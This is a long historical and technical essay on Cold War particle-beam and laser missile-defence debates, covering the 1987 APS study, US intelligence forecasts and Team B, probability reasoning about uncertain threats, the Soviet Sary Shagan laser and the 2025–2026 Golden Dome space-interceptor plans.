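A hydrogen atom has no net charge, so it does not repel its neighbours or curve in a magnetic field. But an accelerator can push only charged particles, so designers start with hydrogen atoms that carry an extra electron. They accelerate these negative ions, aim them with magnets and strip off the extra electron as the beam leaves the machine.

Using neutral atoms removes the two worst problems in space but does not help near the ground. Air strips the electron from a fast hydrogen atom, leaving a proton whose path is bent by the Earth's magnetic field. The APS panel put the lowest useful altitude at about 120 kilometres for atoms with energies of a few hundred million electronvolts. Neutral beams therefore cannot replace the ground-based weapon that Keegan described. They require a large accelerator in orbit and cannot hit a missile until it has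 climbed above most of the air.

The beam must also start out almost perfectly parallel. The panel wanted it to spread by no more than 0.75 to 1.5 microradians, or about a metre for every 1,000 kilometres. Once the atoms are neutral, magnets cannot correct their course, and the operator cannot easily see how far off a shot was.

Keegan's supporters were right that Soviet scientists were good at particle-beam work. Los Alamos ran the American neutral-beam programme, White Horse. According to Physics Today, the White Horse team took the ideas for its ion source and the first stage of its accelerator from openly published Russian research. A Brookhaven scientist told the magazine that two Moscow physicists held a Soviet patent on the accelerator stage.

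### How small a spot a laser can make

Light has no charge, so a laser beam avoids both repulsion and magnetic bending. But any beam of light spreads as it travels, an effect called diffraction. A perfect mirror of diameter D, focusing light of wavelength λ on a target at range R, makes a bright spot with a diameter of about

d = 2.44 λR / D.

About 84 percent of the power falls inside that spot. Even with perfect optics, making the spot smaller requires a shorter wavelength, a larger mirror or a shorter range.

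*Debate on APS Directed-Energy Weapons Study* (Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel, 1987) discusses an orbiting chemical laser, which draws its energy from reacting gases, with a wavelength of 2.7 micrometres, a power of 20 megawatts and a mirror 10 metres wide. The paper is an exchange between a Los Alamos physicist who defended beam research and the two chairmen of the APS panel. At 1,000 kilometres, the laser's spot would be about 66 centimetres across, and each square centimetre would receive about 4.9 kilowatts. *The Strategic Offense Initiative?* (Westwick, 2008) uses one kilojoule per square centimetre as an example of what a defensive laser might deliver to a rising missile. The orbiting laser would deliver that in 0.2 seconds at 1,000 kilometres. At 2,000 kilometres, the spot would have four times the area, so it would take 0.8 seconds.

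Canavan considered an attack by 1,000 missiles that the defence had to destroy in 100 seconds, with ten mirrors in range. If the same numbers apply to the orbiting lasers, each must destroy one missile per second. At 1,000 kilometres, a laser could do this and have ample time to turn to the next target. At 2,000 kilometres, it would have only 0.2 seconds to turn. If shielding made each missile ten times harder to destroy, the laser would need two seconds per missile even at 1,000 kilometres, and most of the attack would get through. The same equation can therefore support either side of the argument, depending on the range and the hardness of the missile.

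Nobody had such a laser in 1987. The best American chemical laser had produced a little over one megawatt, and the Hubble Space Telescope's mirror was 2.4 metres wide. A one-megawatt laser at the same wavelength, focused by a Hubble-sized mirror, would take about 70 seconds to destroy an unshielded missile 1,000 kilometres away.

Aiming is also difficult. The beam in the worked case is so narrow that the defender must aim it to within a fraction of a microradian, which is well under a metre at 1,000 kilometres. The defender would first see the missile's exhaust, which is far brighter than the missile. The APS panel warned that the missile's position within the glow depends on the engine, the fuel and the altitude, and that an attacker could vary it in ways the defender could not predict.

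### What the American Physical Society found in 1987

The APS convened its panel because physicists disagreed widely after Reagan's speech. The members came from universities, industry, the weapons laboratories and the armed forces, and their report was unanimous. They compared what engineers had achieved with what defending the whole country would require. The candidate weapons included excimer lasers, which produce pulses of ultraviolet light from short-lived molecules, and free-electron lasers, which make light by sending electrons through a row of alternating magnets.

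| Weapon | What engineers had achieved | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride chemical laser | Just over 1 megawatt | 20 times in power (first printed as 100) |
| Atomic iodine laser | 5 kilowatts | At least 100,000 times in power |
| Excimer laser | 10 kilojoules in one pulse | At least 10,000 times in energy per pulse |
| Free-electron laser, near 1 micrometre | Peaks of about 1 megawatt | 100,000 to 1 million times in peak power |
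| Neutral particle beam | Full energy at a hundredth of the current | 100 times in voltage and in share of time switched on, at full current |
| Electron beam guided by a laser | Guided over 95 metres, for a range of over 1,000 kilometres | 10 times in voltage, 100 in pulse length, 1,000 in average power |

The panel gave no such figure for the X-ray laser, a device powered by a nuclear explosion, because its physics was still too uncertain.

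Engineers had to overcome several of these shortfalls at once in the same machine, which made the task harder. More power tends to heat the mirrors and distort the beam, for example, and a neutral beam had to gain voltage without spreading any faster. Ground-based lasers also had to cope with cloud, a problem that had puzzled American analysts of the Soviet laser programme in 1982. The panel suggested building copies of each laser at different sites. With five sites that had independent weather, there would be a 99.7 percent chance of a clear sky over at least one.

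Bloembergen and colleagues wrote in 1987 that nobody yet knew enough to say whether engineers could close the gaps, and that finding out would take a decade or more of intensive research even in the best circumstances. They did not call beam weapons impossible, and they gave no probability that the weapons would eventually work.

### The reply that engineers would close the gap

Defenders of beam weapons had been disputing such calculations for years. In 1981 the physicist Richard Garwin estimated that a space-based laser defence needed a beam at least a million times brighter than any ground-based system had produced. Douglas Tanimoto, who had run the Pentagon's research on directed-energy weapons, told Physics Today that such estimates ignored great improvements in pointing. He thought critics of the weapons often chose numbers that were too cautious by several powers of ten.

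The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization, the Pentagon office in charge of SDI, replied to the APS in *Perspectives On The American Physical Society Directed Energy Report* (1987). It called the panel's conclusions "unduly pessimistic" and out of date. The office reported that, since the panel had gathered its information, engineers had made an ion source that ran continuously and gave 50 percent more current than a neutral beam required. They had also accelerated the full current to 5 million electronvolts without spoiling the beam. The office called the rest "a modest extrapolation", but if the weapon needed 250 million electronvolts, the beam's energy still had to increase about fiftyfold.

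The critics also found a real mistake in the panel's summary, which put chemical lasers at 200 kilowatts, a hundredth of the power they needed, when the best had exceeded a megawatt. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the APS who chaired SDI's scientific advisory committee, told Republican members of Congress that the panel's errors all made defence seem harder than it was. But Physics Today (1987) traced this error to the SDI office, which had altered the panel's correct figure during a secrecy review and later allowed the panel to restore it. The panel then corrected a chapter but forgot to correct the summary. Its chairmen added that the record-setting laser could not be made much more powerful, so engineers would need a new design.

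Most of the other disputes concerned assumptions. Canavan assumed that lasers would fire at targets about 1,000 kilometres away. The chairmen replied that this range required satellites to orbit only about 500 kilometres up. They thought this was the lowest plausible orbit, because satellites at 300 kilometres would be too easy to attack. Most of the designs presented to the panel had satellites orbiting at about 1,000 kilometres, with lasers that could reach about 2,000. Canavan and the chairmen also disagreed about how much damage a neutral particle beam had to do. Canavan said that one joule per gram would upset a missile's electronics, but that the panel had used 100, which is enough to melt parts of a warhead. The chairmen concluded that the two sides agreed on the basic physics and the equations.

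Petras Avizonis, a panel member from the Air Force Weapons Laboratory, gave the most careful version of the defenders' case. He told the *Albuquerque Tribune* that the panel had found "no basic science that said you cannot do it", but that engineers would have to do much more work before anyone knew whether such a defence could be effective.

He was right about neutral beams and lasers in space. No law of nature prevents a 20-megawatt laser or a 10-metre mirror in orbit, and engineers sometimes overcome shortfalls of this kind. No amount of government spending can remove the other limits. Charged beams spread in a vacuum and bend in a magnetic field, air absorbs their energy, and diffraction limits how tightly a beam can be focused. Designers can only work around these limits, and each workaround creates new engineering problems. For example, a beam of neutral atoms avoids the spreading and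 bending caused by charge, but its accelerator has to be in orbit.

Keegan's weapon faced physical limits that better engineering could not remove. A ground-based proton beam meant to destroy warheads at long range would both lose energy in the air and bend in the Earth's magnetic field, and better welding or larger capacitors would not have helped with either problem. SDI's lasers faced fewer absolute barriers, so a Soviet physicist could sincerely doubt them without being able to prove that they would fail.

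The physics alone did not settle what the government should do. The APS council went further than its panel and urged the government not to commit early to deploying any part of SDI. In an open letter in Physics Today, *The APS Council and the DEW study* (1987), some panel members objected that the council had attached its own statement to a selection of their findings.

### Space-based missile defence in 2025 and 2026

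While the APS panel was at work, the SDI office shifted its near-term plans from beams to interceptors, small rockets that destroy a missile by hitting it. The United States has now returned to that idea. On 27 January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a national missile defence, soon renamed Golden Dome, that was to include interceptors in space. They would attack missiles in the boost phase, the first three to five minutes of flight, while the engines are burning and before the warheads and decoys separate. *The "Golden Dome": Space-Based Interceptors and Their Implications*, the abstract of an invited APS talk, explains that basing interceptors in space is attractive because those on land, at sea or in the air could not reach the missiles in time from safe positions.

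Interceptors don't need a powerful beam, but they are far slower than light. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute estimates in The Cipher Brief's *Golden Dome Billion Dollar Gamble* that an interceptor would have about 150 seconds to reach its target once the defence had detected and tracked the launch. At an average of five kilometres per second, it would cover 750 kilometres. An interceptor in low orbit circles the Earth in about 90 minutes, so it spends only a few minutes of each orbit that close to any launch site. Nearly all the interceptors the country must buy are therefore out of reach at any given moment.

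In the newest official estimate, from May 2026, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) put the cost of a system broadly like the one Trump had ordered at $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Space-based interceptors account for about 70 percent of the cost of buying it. CBO assumed 7,800 satellites, which could engage ten intercontinental missiles launched almost at once, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026). That is 780 satellites per missile, so if the number grew in proportion, stopping 100 missiles launched together from one region would take 78,000.

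The administration's estimate is about $185 billion, although TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* (2026) notes that it may cover only part of the system. *Missing the Mark* (2026), by Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that campaigns against wasteful spending, cites an estimate of $3.6 trillion for an expansive version and ratios as high as 1,600 interceptors per missile. Much of the difference comes from what each estimate includes and how large an attack the system must stop. Cheaper rockets have cut the price of launching a satellite since the APS last costed such a system, but the Arms Control Association points out that the number of satellites matters just as much.

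Some companies hope to cut costs with much lighter interceptors, but physics limits how light a fast interceptor can be. A rocket must carry the fuel it has yet to burn, so its starting mass rises steeply with the speed it has to gain. With an exhaust speed of 2.8 kilometres per second, a rocket must start at about four times its final mass to gain four kilometres per second, and at more than eight times to gain six. The physicist David Wright applied this reasoning to "Brilliant Swarms", a proposal by the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton. According to a summary of his paper in *Golden Dome's Space-Based Missile Defense Has a Physics Problem* (defensehub, 2026), the lightweight design could not intercept missiles in the boost phase, because interceptors fast enough to do so need a very large mass of propellant.

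Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, conclude that space-based interceptors would be expensive and easy to defeat, since Russia and China could readily develop effective countermeasures. General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, is more hopeful about the technology. He says he believes the United States has "proven every element of the physics", but has not proven that it can build enough satellites at an acceptable cost (Arms Control Association, *Golden Dome Czar Studying Architecture Options*, 2025). His claim about the physics is stronger than any that SDI's defenders could make for beams in 1987, but the number of satellites needed also depends on physics, through the interceptor's speed and the length of the boost phase.

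The Space Force has signed 20 agreements with 12 companies and wants to demonstrate an interceptor system by 2028, according to Space Systems Command, its procurement arm. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reported in August that Golden Dome's first large tests checked software and the links between sensors and weapons. According to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Leader Questions Feasibility Of Space-Based Interceptors* (2026), Guetlein had already said that he would not produce the interceptors unless they proved "affordable and scalable".

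## How intelligence estimates handled the doubt: dates, dissents and low probabilities

The APS panel could decline to say how likely beam weapons were to work, but intelligence analysts had less freedom because officials wanted to know when to expect Soviet ones. In 1982 President Reagan's national security adviser asked the agencies for a full assessment of Soviet missile defence, partly for use in reviewing the ABM Treaty. The Director of Central Intelligence issued the agencies' estimate that October, and it included dates for several weapons that might never work.

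### What the agencies forecast in October 1982

Most of the dates were conditional. The agencies estimated that a Soviet ground-based particle-beam prototype was at least 10 to 15 years away, if one was feasible at all, and gave no probability that it was. A busy reader could easily forget the "at least" and the "if" and remember the figure as an arrival date.

The agencies expected Soviet scientists to spend the 1980s testing whether a large ground-based laser at their test range could be useful against missiles. If it could, engineers would have to build a prototype, which would not begin tests until the early 1990s. The finished weapon would probably not enter service until after 2000. For lasers in space, the agencies expected no prototype until after 1990 and no working system until after 2000, partly because the Soviet Union would need rockets with perhaps ten times the capacity of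 its existing ones. They thought particle beams were more feasible in space than on the ground, but considered a prototype able to destroy warheads unlikely before the end of the century.

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) and Army intelligence dissented on the ground-based laser. They argued that if the laser at the test range succeeded against warheads, Soviet engineers would not need a new prototype, so the weapon could be in service by the early to mid-1990s. The disagreement over whether a new prototype was needed put the two forecasts at least five years apart, and neither side had to claim that the laser would work.

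The DIA also argued, alone, that Soviet engineers could probably deploy a weaker particle beam in space in the 1990s that would disrupt a missile's electronics without destroying the missile. Canavan and the chairmen of the APS panel argued over the same distinction in 1987. The agencies recorded such dissents in the text, with the name of each office, so readers could see what the disagreement was about, which a compromise date of 1998 would have hidden.

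The agencies saw a 10 to 30 percent chance that the Soviet Union would abandon the ABM Treaty in the 1980s and deploy more interceptors than it allowed. Army intelligence, which had taken the more alarming side on lasers, put the chance at 10 percent or less because the treaty served Soviet interests so well. It added that even a breakthrough in principle would be hard to turn into a weapon within the decade. The DIA thought the majority might have understated the danger, but said the evidence did not allow a confident estimate.

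The estimate also contained graphs showing how fast the Soviet Union could deploy up to 3,500 interceptor launchers if its leaders had decided to do so in 1982, a year the analysts admitted they had chosen arbitrarily. The analysts warned in a note under the graphs that these did not represent judgements about likelihood, but anyone who saw a graph copied without the note could have mistaken it for a forecast.

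### Team B and the case for a darker view

Six years earlier, a group of outsiders had argued that the estimates understated the Soviet threat. President Gerald Ford's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board believed the agencies had been underrating Soviet strategic weapons. In 1976 it persuaded George Bush, then the director of the CIA, to let outside experts review the same evidence. Three "B Teams" did so, two on technical questions and one on Soviet objectives. The name Team B usually refers to the third, led by the historian Richard Pipes, which set out its case in the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976).

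The organisers chose people for their "more somber view" of the Soviet threat and gave them at most twelve weeks. Keegan was among those who briefed them. One member, Daniel Graham, criticised Keegan's chain of worst-case assumptions the following year.

Team B gave no date for beam weapons. It argued that because Soviet research was expensive and vigorous, the Soviet Union must think success more likely, and closer, than the United States did. Team B may have read Soviet hopes correctly, but those hopes could have been mistaken, and the size of the Soviet budget was weak evidence about whether a beam could reach a warhead.

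Team B's reasoning about submarines was worse. The agencies had judged that the Soviet Union had little prospect of finding American missile submarines in the open ocean within ten years. Team B replied that, given how much the Soviets had spent on the problem, the absence of a deployed detection system was "difficult to understand". It suggested that they might already have deployed one that Americans had not recognised.

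Heavy spending is some evidence that a system exists, but failing to see one is evidence against it, unless the system would be completely invisible. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20 percent chance that a system exists, and American intelligence would notice an existing system half the time. If nobody has noticed one, the chance falls to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.80), or about 11 percent. Team B was right that the chance was not zero, but it should have lowered its estimate because, as it had observed itself, nobody had seen a system. In 1986 the agencies still judged that the Soviet Union lacked an effective way to find the submarines at sea.

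Team B's main complaint was about "mirror-imaging", the habit of assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits the team with exposing this and other faults, and argues that some of them still affect American assessments. The habit was real, and it probably helped to cause the mistake at Semipalatinsk, where analysts took a rocket test site for a weapon. Team B, however, had warned only that mirror-imaging would make the Soviet Union look less dangerous than it was.

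In *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence approved of outside reviews and found the two technical teams constructive. But it concluded that the choice of members for the team on Soviet objectives had "predetermined" the outcome. It also blamed the agencies for sending fairly junior analysts to debate famous opponents.

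Senator Gary Hart added that worst-case analysis was valuable but should not be the main basis for an estimate. He wanted the director to list what an adversary might do and then give his best judgement of what was likely. In the 1982 estimate, the agencies did this for the treaty but only partly for beam weapons, because they never said how likely such weapons were to prove feasible.

### How the forecasts changed from 1983 to 1986

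In a 1983 estimate of Soviet military technology, the agencies considered whether a sudden breakthrough might make their predicted dates wrong. The National Intelligence Council's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II* (1984) reproduces their summary. They thought the Soviet Union was generally unlikely to make a surprise advance within ten years that would give it a revolutionary weapon. It took about nine to 12 years to turn a major advance into a working weapon, and Soviet computers were five to 15 years behind American ones. But they did not rule out a surprise, and they named directed energy as one of the fields that worried them most.

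The nine-to-12-year rule gives some support to the 1982 dissent. If the laser at the test range had succeeded against warheads in 1985, a weapon might have followed between 1994 and 1997. But the agencies kept the majority's view that a laser able to destroy missiles, if feasible, would probably not be in service until after the turn of the century.

Analysts were bolder about lasers for attacking satellites, which are easier targets than warheads because they are fragile and follow predictable orbits. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Nuclear Conflict Through the Mid-1990s* (April 1985) gave an even chance that the Soviet Union would test a prototype laser in low orbit in the early 1990s. Analysts thought it would probably not test a particle-beam weapon in space before 2000.

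That December, the CIA's *Soviet Space Programs* (1985) repeated the estimate of an even chance, which the CIA and the other agencies defined in the second volume as 40 to 60 percent. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented, partly because the agencies had for years projected that Soviet tests of lasers in space could come much sooner than later events bore out. This record was useful evidence because no one needed to know more about Soviet lasers to use it.

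In October 1982 the agencies estimated that a prototype of a long-range, ground-based Soviet particle beam weapon was at least 10 to 15 years away, which meant 1992 to 1997 at the earliest. In December 1985 they again estimated at least 10 to 15 years, which moved the earliest dates to between 1995 and 2000. The two forecasts are consistent, since both were minimums. But the estimated wait had not shortened in three years, which suggests either that Soviet scientists had made little visible progress or that the analysts had reused a convenient phrase.

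In April 1986 the agencies cut their estimate of the chance that the Soviet Union would begin deploying widespread missile defences in the 1980s to about 10 percent. The CIA's *Soviet Forces and Capabilities for Strategic Nuclear Conflict Through the Mid-1990s* (1986) prints the old figure of 10 to 30 percent beside the new one so that readers can see the change, as the Senate committee had asked in 1978. The agencies thought the likely response, especially a united Western commitment to SDI, would deter Soviet leaders. The DIA still thought the danger might be greater. The intelligence offices of the Army and the Energy Department shared the State Department's doubts about the orbital laser test.

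### How the forecasts turned out

| Forecast | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| No ground-based particle-beam prototype for at least 10 to 15 years | All agencies, 1982 | No known prototype by 1997 |
| Ground-based anti-missile laser probably in service only after 2000 | Majority, 1982 | None in service by 2000 |
| The same laser in service by the early to middle 1990s, if tests succeeded | DIA and Army, 1982 | None in service |
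| Particle beam in space that disrupts missile electronics, probably possible in the 1990s | DIA, 1982 | No known deployment |
| 10 to 30 percent chance that the Soviet Union abandons the ABM Treaty in the 1980s | Majority, 1982 | It stayed in the treaty |
| Even chance of an anti-satellite laser test in orbit in the early 1990s | Majority, 1985 and 1986 | No such test |
| Low chance of that test | State, December 1985; State, Army and Energy, 1986 | No such test |

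The cautious forecasts did better, but several of them were easy to get right. A forecast that a weapon will not arrive before 2000 is correct if the weapon never arrives. The majority deserves credit for rejecting earlier dates, especially since some of Robinson's officials had expected a particle-beam prototype by 1978, but it never predicted that the weapons would fail. The dissent on the laser also assumed successful tests, so the fact that no weapon appeared does not prove that Soviet engineers would have needed another prototype.

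The forecasts with percentages are easier to compare, though one event is only weak evidence. If "low" meant 10 percent, the dissenters gave the actual outcome for the orbital laser a 90 percent chance and the majority gave it 50 percent, so the result favours the dissenters by 1.8 to 1. The treaty result favours a 10 percent forecast over a 20 percent forecast by only 0.9 to 0.8, which is almost no difference.

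The Soviet Union collapsed in December 1991, early in the period the agencies had given for the laser test. They had assumed that the state would keep funding the work, and in 1986 had judged that economic problems alone would not make Soviet leaders abandon major strategic weapons. The absence of a test is therefore only partial evidence that the agencies misjudged the technology.

### Why six likely steps can make an unlikely weapon

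A weapon can be unlikely even when every stage of its development looks likely. Suppose a Soviet laser defence had to pass six steps. The laser had to reach the necessary power, the mirrors had to survive it, and the beam had to stay on a fast-moving warhead. Engineers then had to deal with cloud, factories had to build the weapon in numbers, and Soviet leaders had to keep paying. If each step has a 70 percent chance once the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance of passing all six is

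0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12.

An analyst could truthfully call each step likely even if the weapon had only a 12 percent chance of appearing. This is easy to miss when a different specialist judges each step, because none of them is responsible for working out the combined probability.

Multiplying the chances of each step can also make a threat look too small, because the steps may share a cause, such as the quality of the whole programme. Suppose a programme with six steps is equally likely to be excellent or poor, and that an excellent one has a 90 percent chance of passing each step and a poor one 50 percent. On average, each step has a 70 percent chance, and multiplying that across all six gives about 12 percent. But an excellent programme passes all six 53 percent of the time and a poor one less than 2 percent, so the overall chance is about 27 percent.

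A rival may also have several routes to the same end. Team B complained that the agencies judged each Soviet programme in isolation and so missed their combined effect. The arithmetic supports this complaint. If three independent programmes each have a 12 percent chance of producing a missile defence, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.88³, or about 32 percent. This reasoning does not make Keegan's theory of Semipalatinsk more probable, because he described a single machine that needed all its parts.

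### When the true explanation is missing from the list

Analysts can also go wrong by comparing too few explanations. Bayes' rule gives the probability of an explanation after new evidence:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / Σ [P(Hᵢ) × P(E | Hᵢ)].

Here P(H) is the probability of explanation H before the evidence, and P(E | H) is the probability of seeing evidence E if H is true. The sum covers every explanation on the analyst's list, so those explanations share all the probability and any unlisted explanation gets none.

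In an example with invented figures, an analyst studying Semipalatinsk starts by giving a beam weapon a 10 percent probability and all the other theories in circulation a combined 90 percent. The analyst estimates a 20 percent chance of seeing the hydrogen deliveries, buried spheres and flames if the site is for a beam weapon, but only a 1 percent chance under the other theories. Bayes' rule then raises the probability of a beam weapon to 69 percent.

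Adding a nuclear rocket to the list changes the answer. If the rocket also starts at 10 percent, taken from the other theories, and has an 80 percent chance of producing the same evidence, it ends at 74 percent and the beam weapon at 19 percent. The first analyst's arithmetic was correct, but more evidence of the same kind would have made the wrong answer look even more certain.

An analyst can reserve some probability for an explanation nobody has thought of, so that they don't give nearly all the probability to the best theory on a short list. This is only a partial remedy, because it is hard to say how well an unknown explanation would fit the evidence.

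In 1985 the agencies considered more explanations for another mysterious site, a large facility that Soviet workers had begun building in 1981 on a mountaintop near Dushanbe, in Tajikistan. The majority thought a directed-energy weapon fitted the evidence best, but considered a station for watching objects in space plausible and only somewhat less likely. State and Army intelligence thought the evidence was too thin to judge. The site became Okno, which uses telescopes to track satellites, so the explanation the majority had ranked lower was correct.

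The agencies took much the same approach to the broader puzzle of Soviet space facilities that they could not match to known programmes. The CIA's estimate of Soviet space programmes allowed that the extra capacity might be for weapons in space, as a worst-case analyst would have assumed, but also that it might serve harmless projects the agencies had not detected, or that older facilities might soon close.

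### Threats that analysts underestimated

Those who favour worst-case planning can point to serious underestimates. In 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union could not have an atomic bomb before mid-1950 and would most probably have one in mid-1953. Soviet scientists exploded their first bomb on 29 August 1949, most of a year before the earliest date the CIA thought possible. The CIA repeated its dates in a memorandum of 20 September, three weeks after the test.

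Team B also found that the agencies had consistently underestimated the growth of the Soviet ICBM force during the 1960s. In the middle of the decade they wrote, "We do not believe that the USSR aims at matching the United States." They did not forecast until 1968 that the Soviet Union would soon overtake the United States in ICBM launchers. They had extrapolated too little from the launchers they could already see because they thought Soviet leaders would be content with a smaller force.

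The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, partly inside a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. American officials became suspicious, especially after anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk in 1979. But Western governments did not understand the size of the programme until Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Satellite photographs were of limited help because a laboratory that grows germs for weapons can look much like one that makes vaccines.

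At the time of the 1982 estimate, the agencies had seen no sign of the large radars in the Soviet interior that some analysts thought a nationwide defence would require. Within a year, American officials disclosed one near Krasnoyarsk.

These cases are good reasons to distrust a reassuring lack of evidence, but weaker reasons to believe in an unproven weapon. In each case somebody had already shown that the weapon could work. The United States had exploded atomic bombs in 1945, both countries already had ICBMs, and the United States had run a biological weapons programme until 1969. The analysts misjudged how fast the Soviet Union would move, how much it wanted to build or how well it could hide its work. The intercontinental rocket, which Vannevar Bush doubted in 1945, is a better precedent for a rival solving a technical problem that leading experts thought too hard.

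### When a low probability justifies a precaution

The agencies admitted at the start of the 1982 estimate that they had difficulty assigning probabilities to rival readings of the evidence. But a Soviet missile defence would have such grave consequences that they considered even a low probability of one "cause for concern". They meant missile defence in general, which was then mostly interceptors, rather than beams in particular.

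The reasoning is sound as far as it goes. A precaution that would prevent a loss is worth taking when

p × L > C,

where p is the probability of the loss, L is its size and C is the cost of the precaution. If the loss would be 1,000 units and the precaution costs 20, it pays at a probability of 5 percent, because the expected loss is 50. At 1 percent the expected loss is only 10, and it doesn't pay. So the word "low" is not enough to settle the matter. Nor is "concern", which might mean anything from commissioning another study to buying a new weapon.

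Some precautions are cheap enough to pass almost any version of this test. One was the Air Force Avionics Laboratory's study of possible Soviet beams (1979). Even a 1 percent chance of a Soviet beam could have justified it, because a secret study costs little and gives the rival almost nothing to react to.

For larger precautions, the rival's reaction is part of the price. If R is the harm that the reaction does, the test becomes

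p × L > C + R.

In the example with a 5 percent probability, the expected loss was 50 and the precaution cost 20. If the rival responds to the precaution in a way that costs another 40 (R), the total cost is 60. That exceeds the expected loss, so the precaution is no longer worth the money. The threat is as large as before, so a planner who leaves out R will still think the money well spent.

In the 1982 estimate, the agencies gave a 10 to 30 percent chance that the Soviet Union would abandon the ABM Treaty and deploy widespread defences. They also judged that if the United States withdrew first, the Soviet Union would deploy more missiles, improve their ability to get through American defences and almost certainly deploy widespread defences of its own. By these judgements, leaving the treaty as insurance against Soviet defences would have made those defences far more likely.

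If the chance rose from 20 percent to 90 percent, the expected harm from Soviet defences would be four and a half times as great. To break even, the American programme would have to remove nearly 80 percent of the harm those defences could do, even ignoring its own cost and the extra Soviet missiles. A very good programme might manage that, but it is a much harder test than showing that a Soviet defence would be dangerous.

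The agencies assumed that Soviet leaders made a similar calculation. They thought the Soviet Union's main reason to stay in the treaty was that leaving would provoke a rapid American build-up. In December 1985 they forecast that the Soviet Union would respond to SDI by improving weapons that could attack SDI's satellites. But they did not weigh such reactions against the benefits of an American programme. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence had observed in 1978 that the estimates were not designed to compare Soviet strengths and weaknesses with American ones, and had recommended that the National Security Council commission separate studies to make that comparison.

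## The Sary Shagan laser: what inspection settled and what it did not

By about 1980 Keegan's supporters were pointing to a new site, Sary Shagan, the Soviet missile-defence test range beside Lake Balkhash, roughly 600 kilometres from the buildings he had described. A senior Pentagon official told *Aviation Week* that new intelligence about the range "pretty well vindicates George", who had been "about 90% correct". The conservative columnist Phyllis Schlafly repeated the remark. She thought it "really doesn't matter" whether Soviet engineers were working on a particle beam or a laser, since either would use an enormous amount of energy.

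Keegan had named a particular weapon at a particular site, so a laser somewhere else would have supported only his broader suspicion that Soviet leaders wanted beam weapons. But the switch to lasers gave his supporters a better case, because both the physics and the intelligence were more favourable to lasers than to particle beams.

### How the Pentagon described the site

The Pentagon made Sary Shagan famous through *Soviet Military Power*, its annual illustrated booklet on the Soviet threat. The space chapter of the 1983 edition described a very large research programme on directed energy but did not mention Sary Shagan. The 1984 edition included an artist's sketch of the site, based on satellite photographs, with a white beam rising from a domed building into the sky. The sketch appeared again in 1985. According to the 1985 caption, the site had "ground-based lasers that could be used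 in an antisatellite role today", and possibly against missiles in the future.

The wording changed from one edition to the next, and so did the dates for a ground-based laser that could destroy missiles.

| Edition | What Soviet lasers could already do to satellites | Possible anti-missile prototype | Possible tests towards deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | "Interfere with" them | Late 1980s | Early 1990s |
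| 1986 | "Limited capability to attack" them | Late 1980s | Early 1990s |
| 1988 | "Some capability to attack" them | Early 1990s | Late 1990s |

The 1985 *Soviet Military Power* said that an operational anti-missile laser was unlikely before 2000, but that Soviet engineers could be ready to deploy one by the early to middle 1990s if they skipped some tests, at significant risk of failure. The earlier date was close to the one the DIA and the Army had defended in their secret dissent of 1982. The 1986 edition dropped the faster schedule and said deployment would probably have to wait until the late 1990s or later.

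The 1988 edition of *Soviet Military Power* was more guarded about Sary Shagan itself, where it said Soviet engineers "are believed to be developing" several lasers. One passage said Soviet lasers had some capability to attack satellites, while another said only that they had some capability to "irradiate" them. Any laser that tracks a satellite irradiates it, so the second claim was compatible with the Soviet account of the site.

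Some American officials doubted that more booklets would help. One wrote in an internal CIA memo, *Unclassified Statement on Soviet Strategic Defense*, that the Pentagon "just doesn't have the credibility needed". He did not object to the message and suggested that the president deliver it on television.

### The argument in Moscow over inviting Americans

Soviet officials replied publicly that the site was only for tracking satellites and that its lasers were thousands of times too weak to destroy one. The physicist Yevgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, wanted to prove it. On 7 February 1987, in *Reference note*, he proposed that Gorbachev invite five to eight American scientists and journalists to look inside the buildings. He complained that the Reagan administration was using the site to win over Congress and US allies, and that a British foreign secretary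 had cited it as the reason for supporting Britain's part in SDI. He thought that exposing one concrete falsehood might have a large political effect.

Velikhov also reported that some officials disagreed with him about the visit. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the general staff, was half in favour but feared that the Pentagon would cite the size of the buildings as proof of future plans. Alexander Koldunov, the commander of the air defence forces, was against it because the Americans might guess those plans. The foreign ministry supported the visit.

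Central Committee staff then argued against him in an undated paper, *Reference Note On the proposal of comrade Y. P. Velikhov*. They feared that visitors would find old equipment in the buildings rather than a powerful weapon, including a bank of ruby lasers that looked "like a museum item", and would conclude that the Soviet Union was either extremely backward or insincere. People would ask why the hosts were showing obsolete machines and what stood elsewhere on the range. Visitors would also pass air defence and missile defence systems on the way.

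The staff called their last objection the key point. They saw no reason to prove that the Soviet Union lacked a laser that could "devalue SDI". If the Americans overestimated Soviet lasers, the mistake might be useful to Moscow, though it was also helping the Pentagon raise money for SDI.

Akhromeyev joined the opponents. He signed a recommendation to refuse the proposal, along with the head of the KGB and the Politburo member responsible for military industry, and the leadership agreed on 12 February. The CPSU Central Committee's *About the proposal of comrade Y. P. Velikhov* (1987) gives their reasons.

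These papers are better evidence than any public Soviet denial, because officials wrote them for their own leaders and had little motive to make Soviet technology look worse than it was. The papers give the laser's power as no more than about five kilowatts.

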